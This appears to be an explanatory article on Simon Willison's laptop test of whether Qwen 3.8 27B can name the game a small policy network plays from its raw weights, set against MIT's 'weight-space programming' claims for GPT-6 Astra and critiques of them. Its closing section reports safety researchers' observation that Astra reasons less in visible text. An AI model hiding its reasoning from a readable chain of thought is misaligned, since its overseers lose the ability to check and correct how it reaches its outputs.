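# Simon Willison's test of whether Qwen 3.8 27B can read neural network weights on a laptop

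## What does it mean to read a network's weights, and who said a language model could?

On 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra can identify which computer game a small neural network plays by reading the raw numbers inside it. The next day the programmer Simon Willison gave the same prompts to Qwen 3.8 27B, a free model that runs on a laptop. He reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) that it identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. The MIT group had presented the skill as surprising even in one of the strongest models in existence, so Willison's test raises the question of how much both results reflect an unusual ability and how much they reflect a puzzle that is easier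 than a list of 17,253 decimals makes it look.

### Weights, layers and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, and those numbers are its weights. The calculation runs through a series of layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes every number that the previous layer produced, multiplies each one by a weight of its own, adds up the products along with one further adjustable number (the unit's bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ outputs

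f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are its weights, b is its bias and f is the fixed function. One common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The results of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the network's answer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. One run through the whole chain, from input to output, is a forward pass. When researchers say how many weights a network has, they usually count the biases too, and the figures below do.

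The game networks in the MIT experiments are policy networks, which take in the state of a game and output a score for each available action. Those scores determine the next move. In a game on a grid, an input might be 1 when the player's piece is on a certain square and 0 otherwise.

People rarely choose weights by hand. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that conventional training measures a network's errors and calculates changes to the weights that should reduce them, and that gradient descent is the family of methods for making those changes. A game has no list of correct moves to check against, so reinforcement learning uses the score instead. The network plays, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make moves that led to reward more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm of this kind, makes a great many updates and limits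 how far each one can shift the policy. The MIT game networks trained for a billion steps of play, according to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), in which a group at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated much of the study.

### Why people usually run a network to study it

Training produces a file of decimals with no comments. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) observes that developers generally treat this file as the output of a learning process and do not expect to read it. A single weight means little alone, because its effect depends on the weights before and after it.

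The order of the numbers doesn't help either, at least in the middle of the network. If someone swaps two hidden units and moves their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the file changes but the network behaves exactly as before. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ such orderings, so a reader can't infer what a hidden unit does from its position. The order of the inputs and outputs is fixed, so the first input always represents the same thing and the first output always represents the same move. A reader who knows what the inputs represent can use them as a starting point.

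Running the network avoids much of this difficulty. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeats the MIT study with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 and describes the usual practice in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside networks. Researchers record activations, the values that units produce for particular inputs. They train small classifiers, called probes, to find out what the activations encode, and they alter units to see what changes. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) also notes that the established methods need forward passes, access to a network's internal states, or both. Ahmed compares working from weights alone to reading a program rather than watching it run.

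Earlier work had also studied networks without running them. Ahmed mentions WeightWatcher, a tool that uses mathematical properties of a network's weight matrices, and no data, to predict how well the network will handle new data. Other researchers had trained language models specifically to read weights. One such system, Weight Oracles, simulated small networks from their weights with up to 99% accuracy, though it left the steps that involve no weights to ordinary code. In another line of work, which Kundu traces to 2023, a language model explained single units, but from their activations on text rather than their weights.

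None of this settles whether a general-purpose language model with no special preparation can do weight reading, which means inferring what a network does from its weights without running it. Ahmed knew of no earlier work that had tried such a model on an arbitrary small network, so the MIT claim was new in that respect.

### The conditions of the test

The strictest form of weight reading is the no-tools condition. The language model gets the weights as text and must answer in one reply. It may not write code, use a calculator or run the network.

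A language model reads text as tokens, which are fragments of words or numbers, and decimals take many tokens. Kundu measured 4.63 tokens per weight for Claude Opus 5.5 when the weights have three decimal places. At that rate, one of the MIT game networks takes about 80,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, though other models divide text differently. Many current models also write at length before they answer, and the tokens in that text are called reasoning tokens. A model without a calculator can use this reasoning to list large weights, compare rows and keep track of which square it has reached.

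GPT-6 Astra was a frontier model, one of the most capable available in November 2026, and OpenAI keeps its weights private. Qwen 3.8 27B is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it. The "27B" stands for 27 billion weights. At 16 bits each, a common precision, they would take up 54 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have. Quantization rounds the weights to a lower precision so that the model fits in less space. The version Willison uses takes up 17 gigabytes, or about five bits per weight.

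### The MIT post

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, all of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published the work as a blog post on Takehi's website and not as a preprint, although Willison and others call it a paper. By the middle of the month, a single tweet about it by Takehi had nearly 10 million views, according to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

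Takehi and colleagues claim that frontier models are surprisingly good at reading and writing the weights of other networks, "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". They call this weight-space programming. It covers describing what a network does, repairing one that fails and writing a new one from scratch, all without the optimizer that normally sets the weights. They also predict that language models that reason about weights will soon take over optimizing them. That prediction goes well beyond their experiments, which they describe as early results.

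The work is unusually easy to check. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the experiments by the strength of their evidence and lists the released materials: every prompt, every reply with a summary of the model's reasoning, all the code Astra ran, and the networks it read or wrote. An audit of all 1,125 of the model's turns confirmed that Astra had no tools beyond those each experiment allowed, which is important for a claim about what a model can do without tools. The public prompts made Willison's rerun possible within a day.

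The weak point is the number of trials, which Kundu counts as one to four for most tests. Kundu also finds no stated rules for marking an answer right or wrong, and no controls in the post, but Goworek and colleagues describe scrambling the weights as the MIT group's own control.

The eight experiments also gave Astra very different kinds of access. Matthew Honnibal, who created the language-processing library spaCy, listed them in a table the day after the post appeared. The table below is adapted from his (Honnibal, 2026, *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*), with more exact sizes where Kundu or Goworek and colleagues give them.

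| Experiment | Weights in the network | Raw weights read as text? | Python allowed? | Could Astra run the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the game a policy network plays | 17,253 | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Name the shape an image network draws | 23,824 | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Name the language a small text model learned, and find the parts that copy earlier text | 7.2 million | No | Yes | No |
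| 4. Repair a policy that drives a simulated car | 171,664 | Yes | No | No, but it saw a recording of one failure |
| 5. Write game-playing networks from scratch | 20,486 | Nothing to read: all weights start at zero | No | No |
| 6. Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | No | Yes | Yes, in up to 50 batches |
| 7. Pick out which of two language models flatters its users | 270 million | No | Yes | At first no; later on up to 16 texts, seeing only attention patterns |
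| 8. Improve a small language model at mathematics | 800 million | No | Yes | Yes, in up to 50 batches |

Honnibal's figures match those of Kundu, who went through the post separately, wherever both report a size. The post's own summary also confirms the first row, 17,253 weights and no tools. In Experiments 6 and 8, each of the MIT group's "50 forward passes" is a batch. A batch was 128 games in the Go experiment, and in the mathematics experiment, by Franzen's account, one request could contain hundreds of examples.

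### One claim, two techniques

Honnibal objects that the post invites readers to treat all this as one skill. Its summary first describes what Astra can do "just by looking at the raw weights", then uses "Likewise" to introduce the repair of a Qwen model, for which Astra wrote Python programs and tested the model on practice problems. Honnibal compares this to a magician who repeats a trick using a different method each time. Because the audience assumes there is only one method, each repetition seems to rule out the explanation they had just thought of.

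According to Honnibal, only Experiments 1, 2 and 4 gave Astra raw numbers without letting it use code or run anything. The largest network in those experiments has 171,664 weights. Astra had Python in every experiment on a language model.

The mixture of techniques matters, Honnibal argues, because a single technique that could both write a small game network from nothing and improve a large existing model would point to a deep capability, something like an overall grasp of how weights produce behaviour. With two techniques, each result has to be judged separately. The Python results then show that Astra can devise and carry out work that a human engineer could do, since engineers routinely write code that analyses or alters weights. Honnibal does not dismiss that, and adds that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all of these tasks.

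Honnibal's criticism of the presentation is fair, though it doesn't affect the individual results. A reader who has just seen the phrase about raw weights has little reason to suspect that the rules change a few lines later, and the word "natively" in the title covers both cases. In the MIT group's defense, Takehi and colleagues define weight-space programming as work in which Astra could not write training loops and had to reason about what each part of a network computes or should compute. All eight experiments fit that definition, with or without Python. They also don't claim in their summary that Astra repaired Qwen by looking alone.

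Astra never ran the text model in Experiment 3, so the task counts as weight reading. But it did the task by multiplying matrices in Python, which is different from spotting a pattern in printed numbers.

Later writers have mostly distinguished between the two kinds of access. Marasini and colleagues, who built a benchmark for these tasks, point out that the original experiments range from raw weights alone to analysis with code and limited feedback on behaviour. Their benchmark limits what each model may run, since a model with unlimited forward passes could find a good edit by trial and error. Willison, citing Honnibal, decided to pursue only the no-tools question as the more interesting one, so the first experiment is the relevant one for his laptop test.

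### Experiment 1: four games

The MIT group trained four policy networks with PPO, one each on simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. In Freeway, a 1981 Atari game, the player steers a chicken up the screen across lanes of traffic. All four versions use a 10-by-10 grid.

Each network receives the grid as five input channels, or layers, each marking one kind of thing. According to Ahmed, the prompt labels them agent (whatever the player controls), moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and previous frame. The last channel presumably lets the network detect motion, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving.

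Five channels of 100 squares make 500 inputs. The code with which Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, unpacks the first layer confirms this, and it also shows that each input feeds 32 units. If a second hidden layer of 32 units follows, and then five outputs, the count runs:

- first hidden layer: 500 × 32 weights + 32 biases = 16,032
- second hidden layer: 32 × 32 weights + 32 biases = 1,056
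- output layer: 32 × 5 weights + 5 biases = 165

The sum is 17,253, which matches the figure in the post. With 500 inputs, 32 units in the first hidden layer and one more hidden layer after it, no other combination of second-layer size and output count gives that total with fewer than 24 outputs. Five outputs also fit the games, which have five actions if "do nothing" is counted alongside the four directions. An anonymous text on Pastebin (2026), apparently a model's reasoning on one of these prompts, lists the same five.

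By the same sum, about 93% of the network's numbers are in the first layer, where every input has a known square and a labelled channel. The part that turns this information into moves has only about 1,200 numbers.

Each line of numbers in the prompt lists the weights that leave one unit, so the first block has 500 lines of 32 numbers. One line might hold the weights for the input that shows the agent is in the bottom left corner, and the next line the weights for the input that shows a moving object is there. The prompt says that the weights belong to one policy network that learned to play a game on this grid by reinforcement learning. It then asks, "Which game was it trained on? Work from the weights." It also says that the model can't use tools and has a single response, and it gives no list of games to choose from. Willison compared the four prompts and found them identical apart from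 the weights.

Astra named Breakout with 99% confidence. In the reasoning Maier reports from the post, the agent must be a paddle because its weights lie along the bottom row, and a game with a paddle at the bottom is Breakout. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) recounts that Astra also drew a diagram of the maze for Pac-Man. Honnibal and Kundu both score the whole experiment as four correct answers out of four.

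The score depends on accepting a near match for Freeway, which Astra labelled "Frogger", according to Goworek and colleagues. In both games an animal has to cross a busy road, and the two could look much the same on a small grid, so a marker might reasonably accept the answer. A marker who required the exact title would give three out of four. Without a published marking rule, nobody can say which standard applied.

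Even on the stricter count, the result is hard to explain by luck, and the weights appear to have guided Astra's answers. The prompts differ only in their weights, so a model that ignored the weights would have no reason to answer one differently from another. If Astra had known the four games in advance and guessed at random each time, it would have had a 1 in 256 chance of matching all four. It did not know them, so its chance was even lower.

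Four networks are too few to show how often the method works, and a correct name does not show how much of the network Astra understood. The channel labels matter here because they identify what the numbers in the first layer represent before the reading starts, which is why Ahmed calls them a semantic anchor. Maier adds that the games were the authors' own grid versions, and that the layout reveals a good deal about them.

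### Experiment 2: three shapes

The second no-tools reading test used three diffusion networks of 23,824 weights each. A diffusion network makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time until an image remains. One network drew circles, one drew squares and one drew triangles. Astra correctly identified the shape each network drew.

This network's last layer connects hidden units to pixels, so its weights, as Maier points out, are already close to images of the shape. A reader could arrange them in a square to view them. The game networks also have a layer that corresponds to a picture, but it is the input, where each number belongs to a square of the board.

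Astra named all three shapes correctly but sketched them as outlines, whereas the networks produce filled ones. The mistake is telling because anyone who could have run the network once and looked at the picture would have caught it.

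## What did Willison run, and what did Qwen answer?

Simon Willison tries out new language models on his own machines and writes about them on his blog. In September 2026 he gave the closing keynote at a developers' conference in San Jose, which Willison (2026) published as *2026 in LLMs (so far)*. For a couple of years he has asked each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a test he calls probably the world's stupidest benchmark. His weight-reading test was similarly informal. He came across an interesting claim and tried it on a model he already had.

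Willison set aside the experiments that used code, citing Honnibal's complaint and Goedecke's analysis of the mathematics experiment. According to Goedecke, Astra had taken much the same steps in that experiment as a human researcher would. That left the no-tools question, which also has a practical advantage, because anyone with a suitable model can repeat the test by submitting one text file and reading one reply.

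### The model

Qwen, the AI research lab of the Chinese company Alibaba, released Qwen 3.8 27B on 14 August 2026, according to ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better* (2026). Its Apache 2 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including for profit. The model accepts images as well as text.

Qwen 3.8 27B is small by current standards but not weak. Willison (2026) noted in *64 posts tagged “qwen”* that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave it 52 on its Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored one point more, with about 28 and 63 times as many weights. In his November post, Willison wrote that the model "somehow feels close to the leading proprietary models of 2025". A success on a laptop in late 2026 would therefore come from a model that would have ranked among the best a year or so earlier.

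His 17-gigabyte file is labeled Q4_K_M, a common recipe for quantization to nominally four bits. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of models, says in its guide *Qwen3.8* that a four-bit version needs 16 to 19 gigabytes of memory, so a Mac with 24 gigabytes would be enough. A long prompt takes up more memory, though, and the weights of a game network make a very long prompt.

Rounding the weights this far could have damaged the model. ByteShape, which also makes compressed versions, found that one of its own files, with under four bits per weight, kept 99.63% of the original's quality. In an essay that Willison recommends, the programmer Sam Rose put the four-bit version of an older, smaller Qwen model closer to 90%. Neither figure is for Willison's exact file or covers weight reading. His test is at least evidence that whatever skill the model used can survive the rounding.

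The model's main drawback on a laptop is its slow speed. It is a dense model, so it uses every weight to produce each token, and the computer has to read nearly all 17 gigabytes each time. In August, Willison (2026) reported speeds of 15 to 30 tokens a second in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*.

Qwen 3.8 27B has an adjustable reasoning effort that defaults to the highest level, "xhigh", which makes the wait longer. At that level it took 21 minutes and used 22,276 reasoning tokens to draw one pelican. When Willison asked it to draw a circle, it generated several minutes of reasoning about colour palettes and drafting marks, then produced an elaborate animation he hadn't asked for. He called the default "hilarious" and advised people to start with low reasoning or none.

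Long reasoning may help with reading weights, though. Willison had already tested this same version of Qwen on addition, using numbers of one to 13 digits and asking for the answer in words. With reasoning off, it got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right, or 23.57%. With medium reasoning, it got 167 of 169. The second trial was much smaller but covered the same range of lengths, so easier questions can't explain such a large difference. In one trace, Qwen wrote out two 13-digit numbers digit by digit and added them column by column. Finding the large values among 17,253 decimals requires similarly careful tracking of numbers, although it needs less exact arithmetic.

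### How to repeat the test

The MIT group's prompts are on GitHub, with one file per game. Each file contains a complete prompt, and only the weights differ between files, so Qwen could not have identified its game from the wording.

He ran the model in LM Studio, a free desktop program for running language models locally, and sent it the prompts with LLM, a command-line tool that he wrote himself. The steps are:

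1. Download the Q4_K_M version of Qwen 3.8 27B in LM Studio.
2. Load it with a long context window. The context window is the number of tokens a model can hold at once, counting both the prompt and its own reasoning.
3. Install LLM and its plugin for LM Studio, llm-lmstudio.
4. Raise the plugin's timeout, and give the tool the address of a prompt file and the name of the model:

`LMSTUDIO_TIMEOUT=900 llm -f [address of prompt.txt] -m lmstudio/qwen/qwen3.8-27b`

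Each address contains the name of the game, but the name doesn't reach the model because the tool fetches the file and uses its contents as the prompt.

The second step matters because the runs failed with errors at LM Studio's default context window of 8,192 tokens. That window is far too small, since the weights alone come to about 80,000 tokens if Qwen divides decimals roughly as Claude does. The 43,506 tokens of reasoning in the Pac-Man run bring the total to around 124,000, well within the model's maximum of 262,144. Willison doesn't say what window size he used in November. In August he had hit the same limit on ordinary questions and fixed it by loading the model with the full 262,144 tokens.

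If the timeout of 900 is in seconds, it is 15 minutes, but every completed run lasted at least three times as long. The limit presumably applies to the time without any output rather than to the whole run. A laptop has to process the entire prompt before producing the first token, and that alone could take minutes with a prompt this long.

Willison's command doesn't set the reasoning effort, and the LM Studio version keeps the model's default. Qwen therefore probably ran at "xhigh", the setting he had warned against. The number of reasoning tokens is consistent with that.

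In the November post, Willison calls the machine just "my laptop". The only laptop he mentioned in August was a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Max chip and 128 gigabytes of memory, so he very probably used that one. An individual can buy this MacBook, but it has over five times the memory of the 24-gigabyte Mac in Unsloth's guide.

### Three answers in under three hours

Willison started with Pac-Man and went on to the other games after it succeeded.

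| Game | Qwen's name for it | Time | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | "A simplified Pac-Man-style gridworld" | 46 min 12 s | 72% |
| Pong | "Pong", then "a Pong-like paddle/ball game" | 1 h 4 min 54 s | 75% |
| Breakout | "Breakout, or an Arkanoid-like paddle/ball/brick game" | 52 min 25 s | 88% |
| Freeway | No answer when Willison published | Still running | None |

The three completed runs took 2 hours and 44 minutes in total. Willison gives the number of reasoning tokens only for Pac-Man. It was 43,506, which works out at 15.7 tokens a second, at the bottom of the range he had measured in August. Qwen's writing speed must have been a little higher, because the run's 46 minutes include the time it spent processing the prompt.

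At the 74 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 43,506 tokens would take just under ten minutes. Owners of slower machines can speed up Qwen 3.8 27B with multi-token prediction, in which a mechanism that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses. Willison had another AI model test this on the DGX Spark, where it raised speed by around 72% over the standard LM Studio file.

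Willison had lower expectations for Freeway because it is less of a classic, and he had needed to look it up himself. By the start of December he had published nothing newer under his blog's Qwen tag, so he hadn't reported there whether that run finished.

Qwen attempted four games but finished only three, which makes its score harder to interpret than "three out of three" suggests. A model that finds no clear pattern may well keep reasoning for longer, and if so, the unfinished run was more likely than the others to end in a wrong answer. Even Astra had called the unfinished game "Frogger".

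### What Qwen got right beyond the names

Each reply included a title and a short description of play, with claims about where things are on the board. These claims are more informative than the titles, because anyone asked to guess a simple game on a grid might say Breakout, but that guess wouldn't include the layout of a particular version.

For Breakout, Qwen described a paddle on the bottom row that moves left and right, with bricks in the top rows. Astra had also found the agent's weights along the bottom row. For Pong, Qwen described a vertical paddle on the right side that moves up and down, with an opponent on the left. Both games have a ball and a paddle, so a reader with only a vague sense of the weights could easily confuse them. Qwen told them apart, and the natural way to do so is by the direction the paddle moves.

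The Pac-Man answer has the most specific detail. Qwen described a fixed maze "with central and corner wall blocks", which anyone can check against the MIT group's version of the game. Willison doesn't report checking it.

Qwen gave the Pac-Man maze and the Pong field as 8 by 8, although all the grids are 10 by 10. It may have meant the playing area, since a wall one square thick around the edge of a 10-by-10 grid leaves 8 by 8 squares to move in, and the Pong answer mentions "wall borders". If the boards have such a border, Qwen worked out the size of the playing area, which would be a better answer than copying the grid size from the prompt.

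Other parts of the descriptions are weaker evidence that Qwen read the weights. "Moving objects/ghosts" and "reward targets/pellets" each pair a channel label from the prompt with a word from Pac-Man. Once Qwen had settled on Pac-Man, it could have matched them without examining the weights further. The statements about scoring have the same problem. In its Breakout answer, Qwen wrote that missing the ball "ends the episode or gives penalty", but a policy network's weights don't record the reward for each move or when a round ended. Qwen could have inferred a penalty from how the network plays, or it may simply have known the rules of Breakout.

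The Pong answer also oddly labels the ball a "reward target" and the opponent the "moving object", though the ball clearly moves too. Perhaps the MIT version of Pong really does put the ball in the reward channel. Or perhaps Qwen found strong weights in that channel and assigned the ball to it to explain them. Qwen would answer "Pong" in either case, so the score doesn't show whether its account of the network is correct or muddled.

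Qwen hedged throughout. Its titles end in "-style" or "-like", and its descriptions list alternatives separated by slashes. For example, it said the Pong player succeeds by "intercepting/returning/scoring the ball". It gave Arkanoid as an alternative to Breakout, which doesn't weaken the answer because Arkanoid is a later game built on the same idea. The slashes are more of a problem, since a description that lists several possible rules is harder to get wrong. A reasonable marker would still accept all three titles.

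Qwen's confidence figures of 72%, 75% and 88% are lower than Astra's 99% for Breakout. If Qwen's figures are accurate and the answers are independent, there was a 48% chance that all three would be right. All three were right, which is unsurprising at those odds, but three answers are too few to show whether Qwen's confidence is accurate or too low.

### Inside the reasoning

Willison published the full reasoning trace for each answer and called the traces "fun to skim, and almost incomprehensible". The passage he quotes is hard to follow because it moves from a question about the agent's channel to some large values seen earlier "near row8 col7/8", and then to a list that begins with "line436 input435".

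This is less obscure than it looks. With five inputs for each square, the programmer's habit of counting from zero gives the formula

input = 5 × (10 × row + column) + channel.

Row 8, column 7 and channel 0, which is the agent's channel, give 5 × 87 + 0 = 435. Line numbers start at one, so this is line 436. In this fragment, Qwen had correctly translated between positions in a long list of numbers and squares on the board, and was collecting the squares where the agent's weights are large. Row 8 is the last row inside a one-square border, which fits the 8-by-8 playing area in the answers.

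The length of the Pac-Man trace also suggests that Qwen picked out some of the numbers and ignored the rest. Writing out every weight once would take nearly twice as many tokens as Qwen used for all its reasoning. Unless Qwen's tokens hold many more digits than Claude's do, it can't have copied out the whole network, let alone calculated what the network would do in one position after another.

Some of the work a model does to reach its answer doesn't appear in its written trace, so "Pac-Man" may have been a candidate answer long before it appears there. The correct indexing is still good evidence that Qwen was using the numbers, because knowledge of arcade games would not connect line 436 with row 8.

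### The same prompt on a larger model

Willison also gave the Breakout prompt to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He ran it through OpenRouter, an online service that passes requests to many models, rather than on the laptop. An earlier model in the series, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, about a hundred times as many as Qwen 3.8 27B.

Kimi also answered Breakout, using 19,493 reasoning tokens in 9 minutes and 41 seconds, or about 34 tokens a second. Qwen took more than five times as long for the same game, partly because of the hardware. But if Qwen generated tokens at the same rate for Breakout as for Pac-Man, it used around 49,000, so Kimi also seems to have needed well under half the reasoning. With one run of each model, and Qwen probably on a setting known for overthinking, this is weak evidence about which model reads weights better. But Kimi's answer makes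 it unlikely that the result depends on some peculiarity of Qwen's.

### How much weight the test can bear

Willison ran this informal experiment within a day of the MIT post and didn't present it as a measurement. He called the Pac-Man answer "impressive" and said he was delighted that a model on his laptop could do this too. He did one run per game, judged the answers himself, and had no controls, such as scrambled weights, to show how much of each answer depended on how the weights were arranged.

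Repeated runs would have been useful because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Unsloth's recommended settings for Qwen's reasoning mode keep that randomness at its usual level, so the same prompt can lead to a different reasoning trace and possibly a different game. Willison was similarly confident that a second run of his addition test would change which sums went wrong. Three successes in a row are also consistent with a wide range of success rates. A model that named these games correctly only 37% of the time would still get all three right in about one of every 20 sets of three.

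The laptop test is, however, cleaner than the original in two respects. Qwen 3.8 27B was already public in August, eleven weeks before the MIT group posted its networks, so it can't have learned the answers from the post or the discussion that followed. The model also ran on Willison's own computer, with no tools connected. With a hosted model, an outsider has to rely on the company or the logs for assurance that nothing else is helping. Willison had given this as a reason for running his addition test on local hardware, where he could control the whole environment.

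Luck is as poor an explanation here as it was for Astra. Even someone who knew the four titles would have only a 1 in 64 chance of matching all three prompts by guessing.

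## How can the game be worked out from the numbers?

A reader can identify the game by finding where on the board each kind of object affects the network and recognising the picture those positions form, without working out any of the network's moves. The first layer contains nearly all the information needed, because each of its inputs represents one channel at one cell of the grid and has 32 weights leading out of it.

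### The first-layer norm

If all 32 weights are close to zero, the network behaves almost identically whether or not the object is on that cell. If some of them are large, the object's arrival changes what the hidden units compute and may change the move. The first-layer norm condenses this into one number. For channel c at the cell in row i and column j, it is

N(c, i, j) = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²),

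where w₁ to w₃₂ are the weights leaving that input. Squaring stops positive and negative weights from cancelling out. The sum is also the same whatever order the hidden units come in, so it doesn't matter that a hidden unit's position carries no information.

Before training, the norms carry no information about the game. The weights usually start as small random numbers, which makes all 500 norms roughly equal. Training then changes each weight in proportion to the input that it multiplies. If a weight w connects input x to a unit whose sum is s, and L is the quantity that training tries to reduce, then

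∂L/∂w = x · ∂L/∂s.

When x is 0 in every frame, the right-hand side is always 0 and the weight keeps its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the training method reduces unused weights. The paddle in Breakout never leaves its row, so a billion steps of play add nothing to the weights on the agent inputs for every other row. On the squares the paddle visits, the weights tend to grow wherever its position helps to choose a good move.

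A wall that occupies the same square in every frame gives a constant input of 1, which doesn't help in choosing a move. Its weights still change during training, by the same amounts as the units' biases, because a bias also acts like a weight on a constant 1. A fixed wall can therefore show up on the map.

The norm measures how strongly the network can respond to an input, which may differ from how it actually responds. A large weight has no effect if it leads to a unit whose output the later layers don't use. Squaring also discards the signs of the weights, so the map cannot show whether the paddle moves towards the ball or away from it.

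### A small example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a network with only four hidden units, so each input has four outgoing weights. All three inputs belong to the agent channel.

| Agent's position | Weights (invented) | Sum of squares | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row, left | 0.6, −0.8, 0.5, −1.0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Centre of the board | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
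| Bottom row, right | 0.8, −0.4, 0.4, −1.0 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

For the first position, the squares are 0.36, 0.64, 0.25 and 1.00. They add up to 2.25, whose square root is 1.5. A plain average would be misleading here, because the weights average −0.05 for the bottom right and 0 for the centre.

The network can respond strongly to the agent at both ends of the bottom row and hardly at all in the centre. That fits a player who slides along the bottom like a paddle, but it also fits one who walks around the edge of the board. A careful reader would work out the response in the other 97 cells before deciding, and then look at the other four channels.

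### The maps of the real networks

Goedecke made these maps for the real networks the day after the MIT post, with three lines of Python. The first line loads a network's file, and the second picks out the 16,000 weights of the first layer. The third arranges them by row, column and channel, then takes the norm of each group of 32. The result is five 10 by 10 grids, one for each channel, which Goedecke shaded as heatmaps. In his text he calls the grid 8 by 8, as Qwen did, presumably leaving out a border, but his code uses 10 by 10.

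In the Breakout network, the agent's large norms form a horizontal line at the bottom, the same clue that Astra gave. The player in Space Invaders also moves along the bottom of the screen, so the other channels are needed to identify the game. Breakout has rows of bricks that stay in place at the top and a ball that can reach most of the board, and Qwen's answer mentioned both.

For Pac-Man, Goedecke points to the weights for moving objects, whose norms trace the maze. Ghosts can't enter walls, so the weights for wall squares get no training, and the corridors stand out. Pong's paddle moves up and down, so it should produce a vertical line, and Qwen placed it on the right.

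Freeway is harder to identify, and Goedecke expects people to recognise "at least the first three games", which presumably excludes it. In the Atari original, the chicken moves only up and down. If the MIT version keeps that rule, its agent map is a vertical line like Pong's, and a reader has to use the traffic to tell the two games apart. Cars cross the full width of the board, so the moving-object map should show whole rows of large norms, with strips of small norms at the top and bottom where the chicken starts and finishes.

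Astra answered "Frogger", but the frog in that game can hop sideways, so its agent map would be a broad patch instead of a single column. If the chicken does stay in one column, the weights contained enough information to tell the two games apart, and Astra either missed it or defaulted to the more famous title.

### Are the maps obvious?

Goedecke considers it "relatively trivial" to calculate which squares matter to the first layer, because the inputs correspond directly to squares and the prompt labels the channels. He thinks a smart human researcher could do everything in the MIT post, including the edit to a language model.

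Two readers objected on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One did not find the heatmaps obvious. Goedecke replied that this reader was probably unfamiliar with how simple reinforcement-learning games look on a grid and with which games people tend to pick for such projects. The other complained that Goedecke wasn't impressed enough. Goedecke answered that he is very impressed, but that the result adds little to what he already believed about models that solve famous problems in mathematics.

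In his first reply, Goedecke concedes more than he seems to intend. If recognising the map takes experience of which games researchers like to use, then some of the answer comes from that experience and not from the weights. He also published the heatmaps labelled with the games' names, which makes the patterns much easier to see. Showing unlabelled maps to people who hadn't read the post would settle the matter, but he doesn't report trying it.

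His argument is still persuasive for Breakout and Pac-Man. Breakout's line along the bottom and Pac-Man's maze are distinctive shapes, and most people who know old arcade games would have a fair chance of recognizing either game from them.

### Doing the sums without a calculator

Drawing the map is harder than recognising it, because it requires computing the norms. Goedecke used Python, and the researcher he imagines presumably would too, but Astra and Qwen had only the text. To compute every norm by hand, a person would have to square 16,000 decimals and add up the squares in 500 groups. At five seconds per square, the squaring alone would take 22 hours.

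Goedecke accepts this. He calls it "neat" that Astra calculated the norms in its head, and adds in a footnote that this is superhuman mental mathematics but not superhuman AI research. Takehi and colleagues claim that the models outdo humans and conventional algorithms. In this experiment, that holds for a human without a calculator but is doubtful for a human who has one. Three lines of conventional code can draw the maps almost instantly but can't identify them.

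Either model may have skipped computing the norms, because comparing the largest weight on each line gives a rough map with much less arithmetic. Let M be the largest weight on a line, ignoring its sign. The norm of that line must lie between M and √32 × M, or about 5.7M. If the largest weight on one line is more than 5.7 times the largest on another, the first line must have the bigger norm, and in practice a smaller ratio is usually enough. In the invented example, the largest weights are 1.0, 0.1 and 1.0, so this method picks out the same two positions as the norms.

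A reader can also leave most of the lines for later, because the agent's channel occupies only every fifth line and its whole map comes from 100 lines. A horizontal bar is still recognisable if a few of its squares are wrong.

### What Qwen wrote down

The reasoning Willison published looks like this shortcut, since Qwen collects the agent's large values one grid square at a time. Its Pac-Man trace was too short for Qwen to have written out an exact norm calculation for every input. Copying one input's 32 weights and their squared values would take around 300 tokens if Qwen splits decimals as Claude does, so even a trace containing nothing else would have covered fewer than a third of the 500 inputs.

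Before Qwen could write that line 436 had large values, it had to find them. Language models do this with a mechanism called attention, which lets them draw on any part of the prompt while producing each token. Qwen compared the sizes inside the forward pass and wrote only the result, so much of its reading doesn't appear in the text. The written list served as a memory. Once a square was on it, Qwen could use that square when producing every later token and build up the shape piece by piece.

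### Astra's shorter notes

This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, compares it to a scratchpad where a model writes down ideas in English to keep track of them. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers have noticed Astra reasoning less in visible text.

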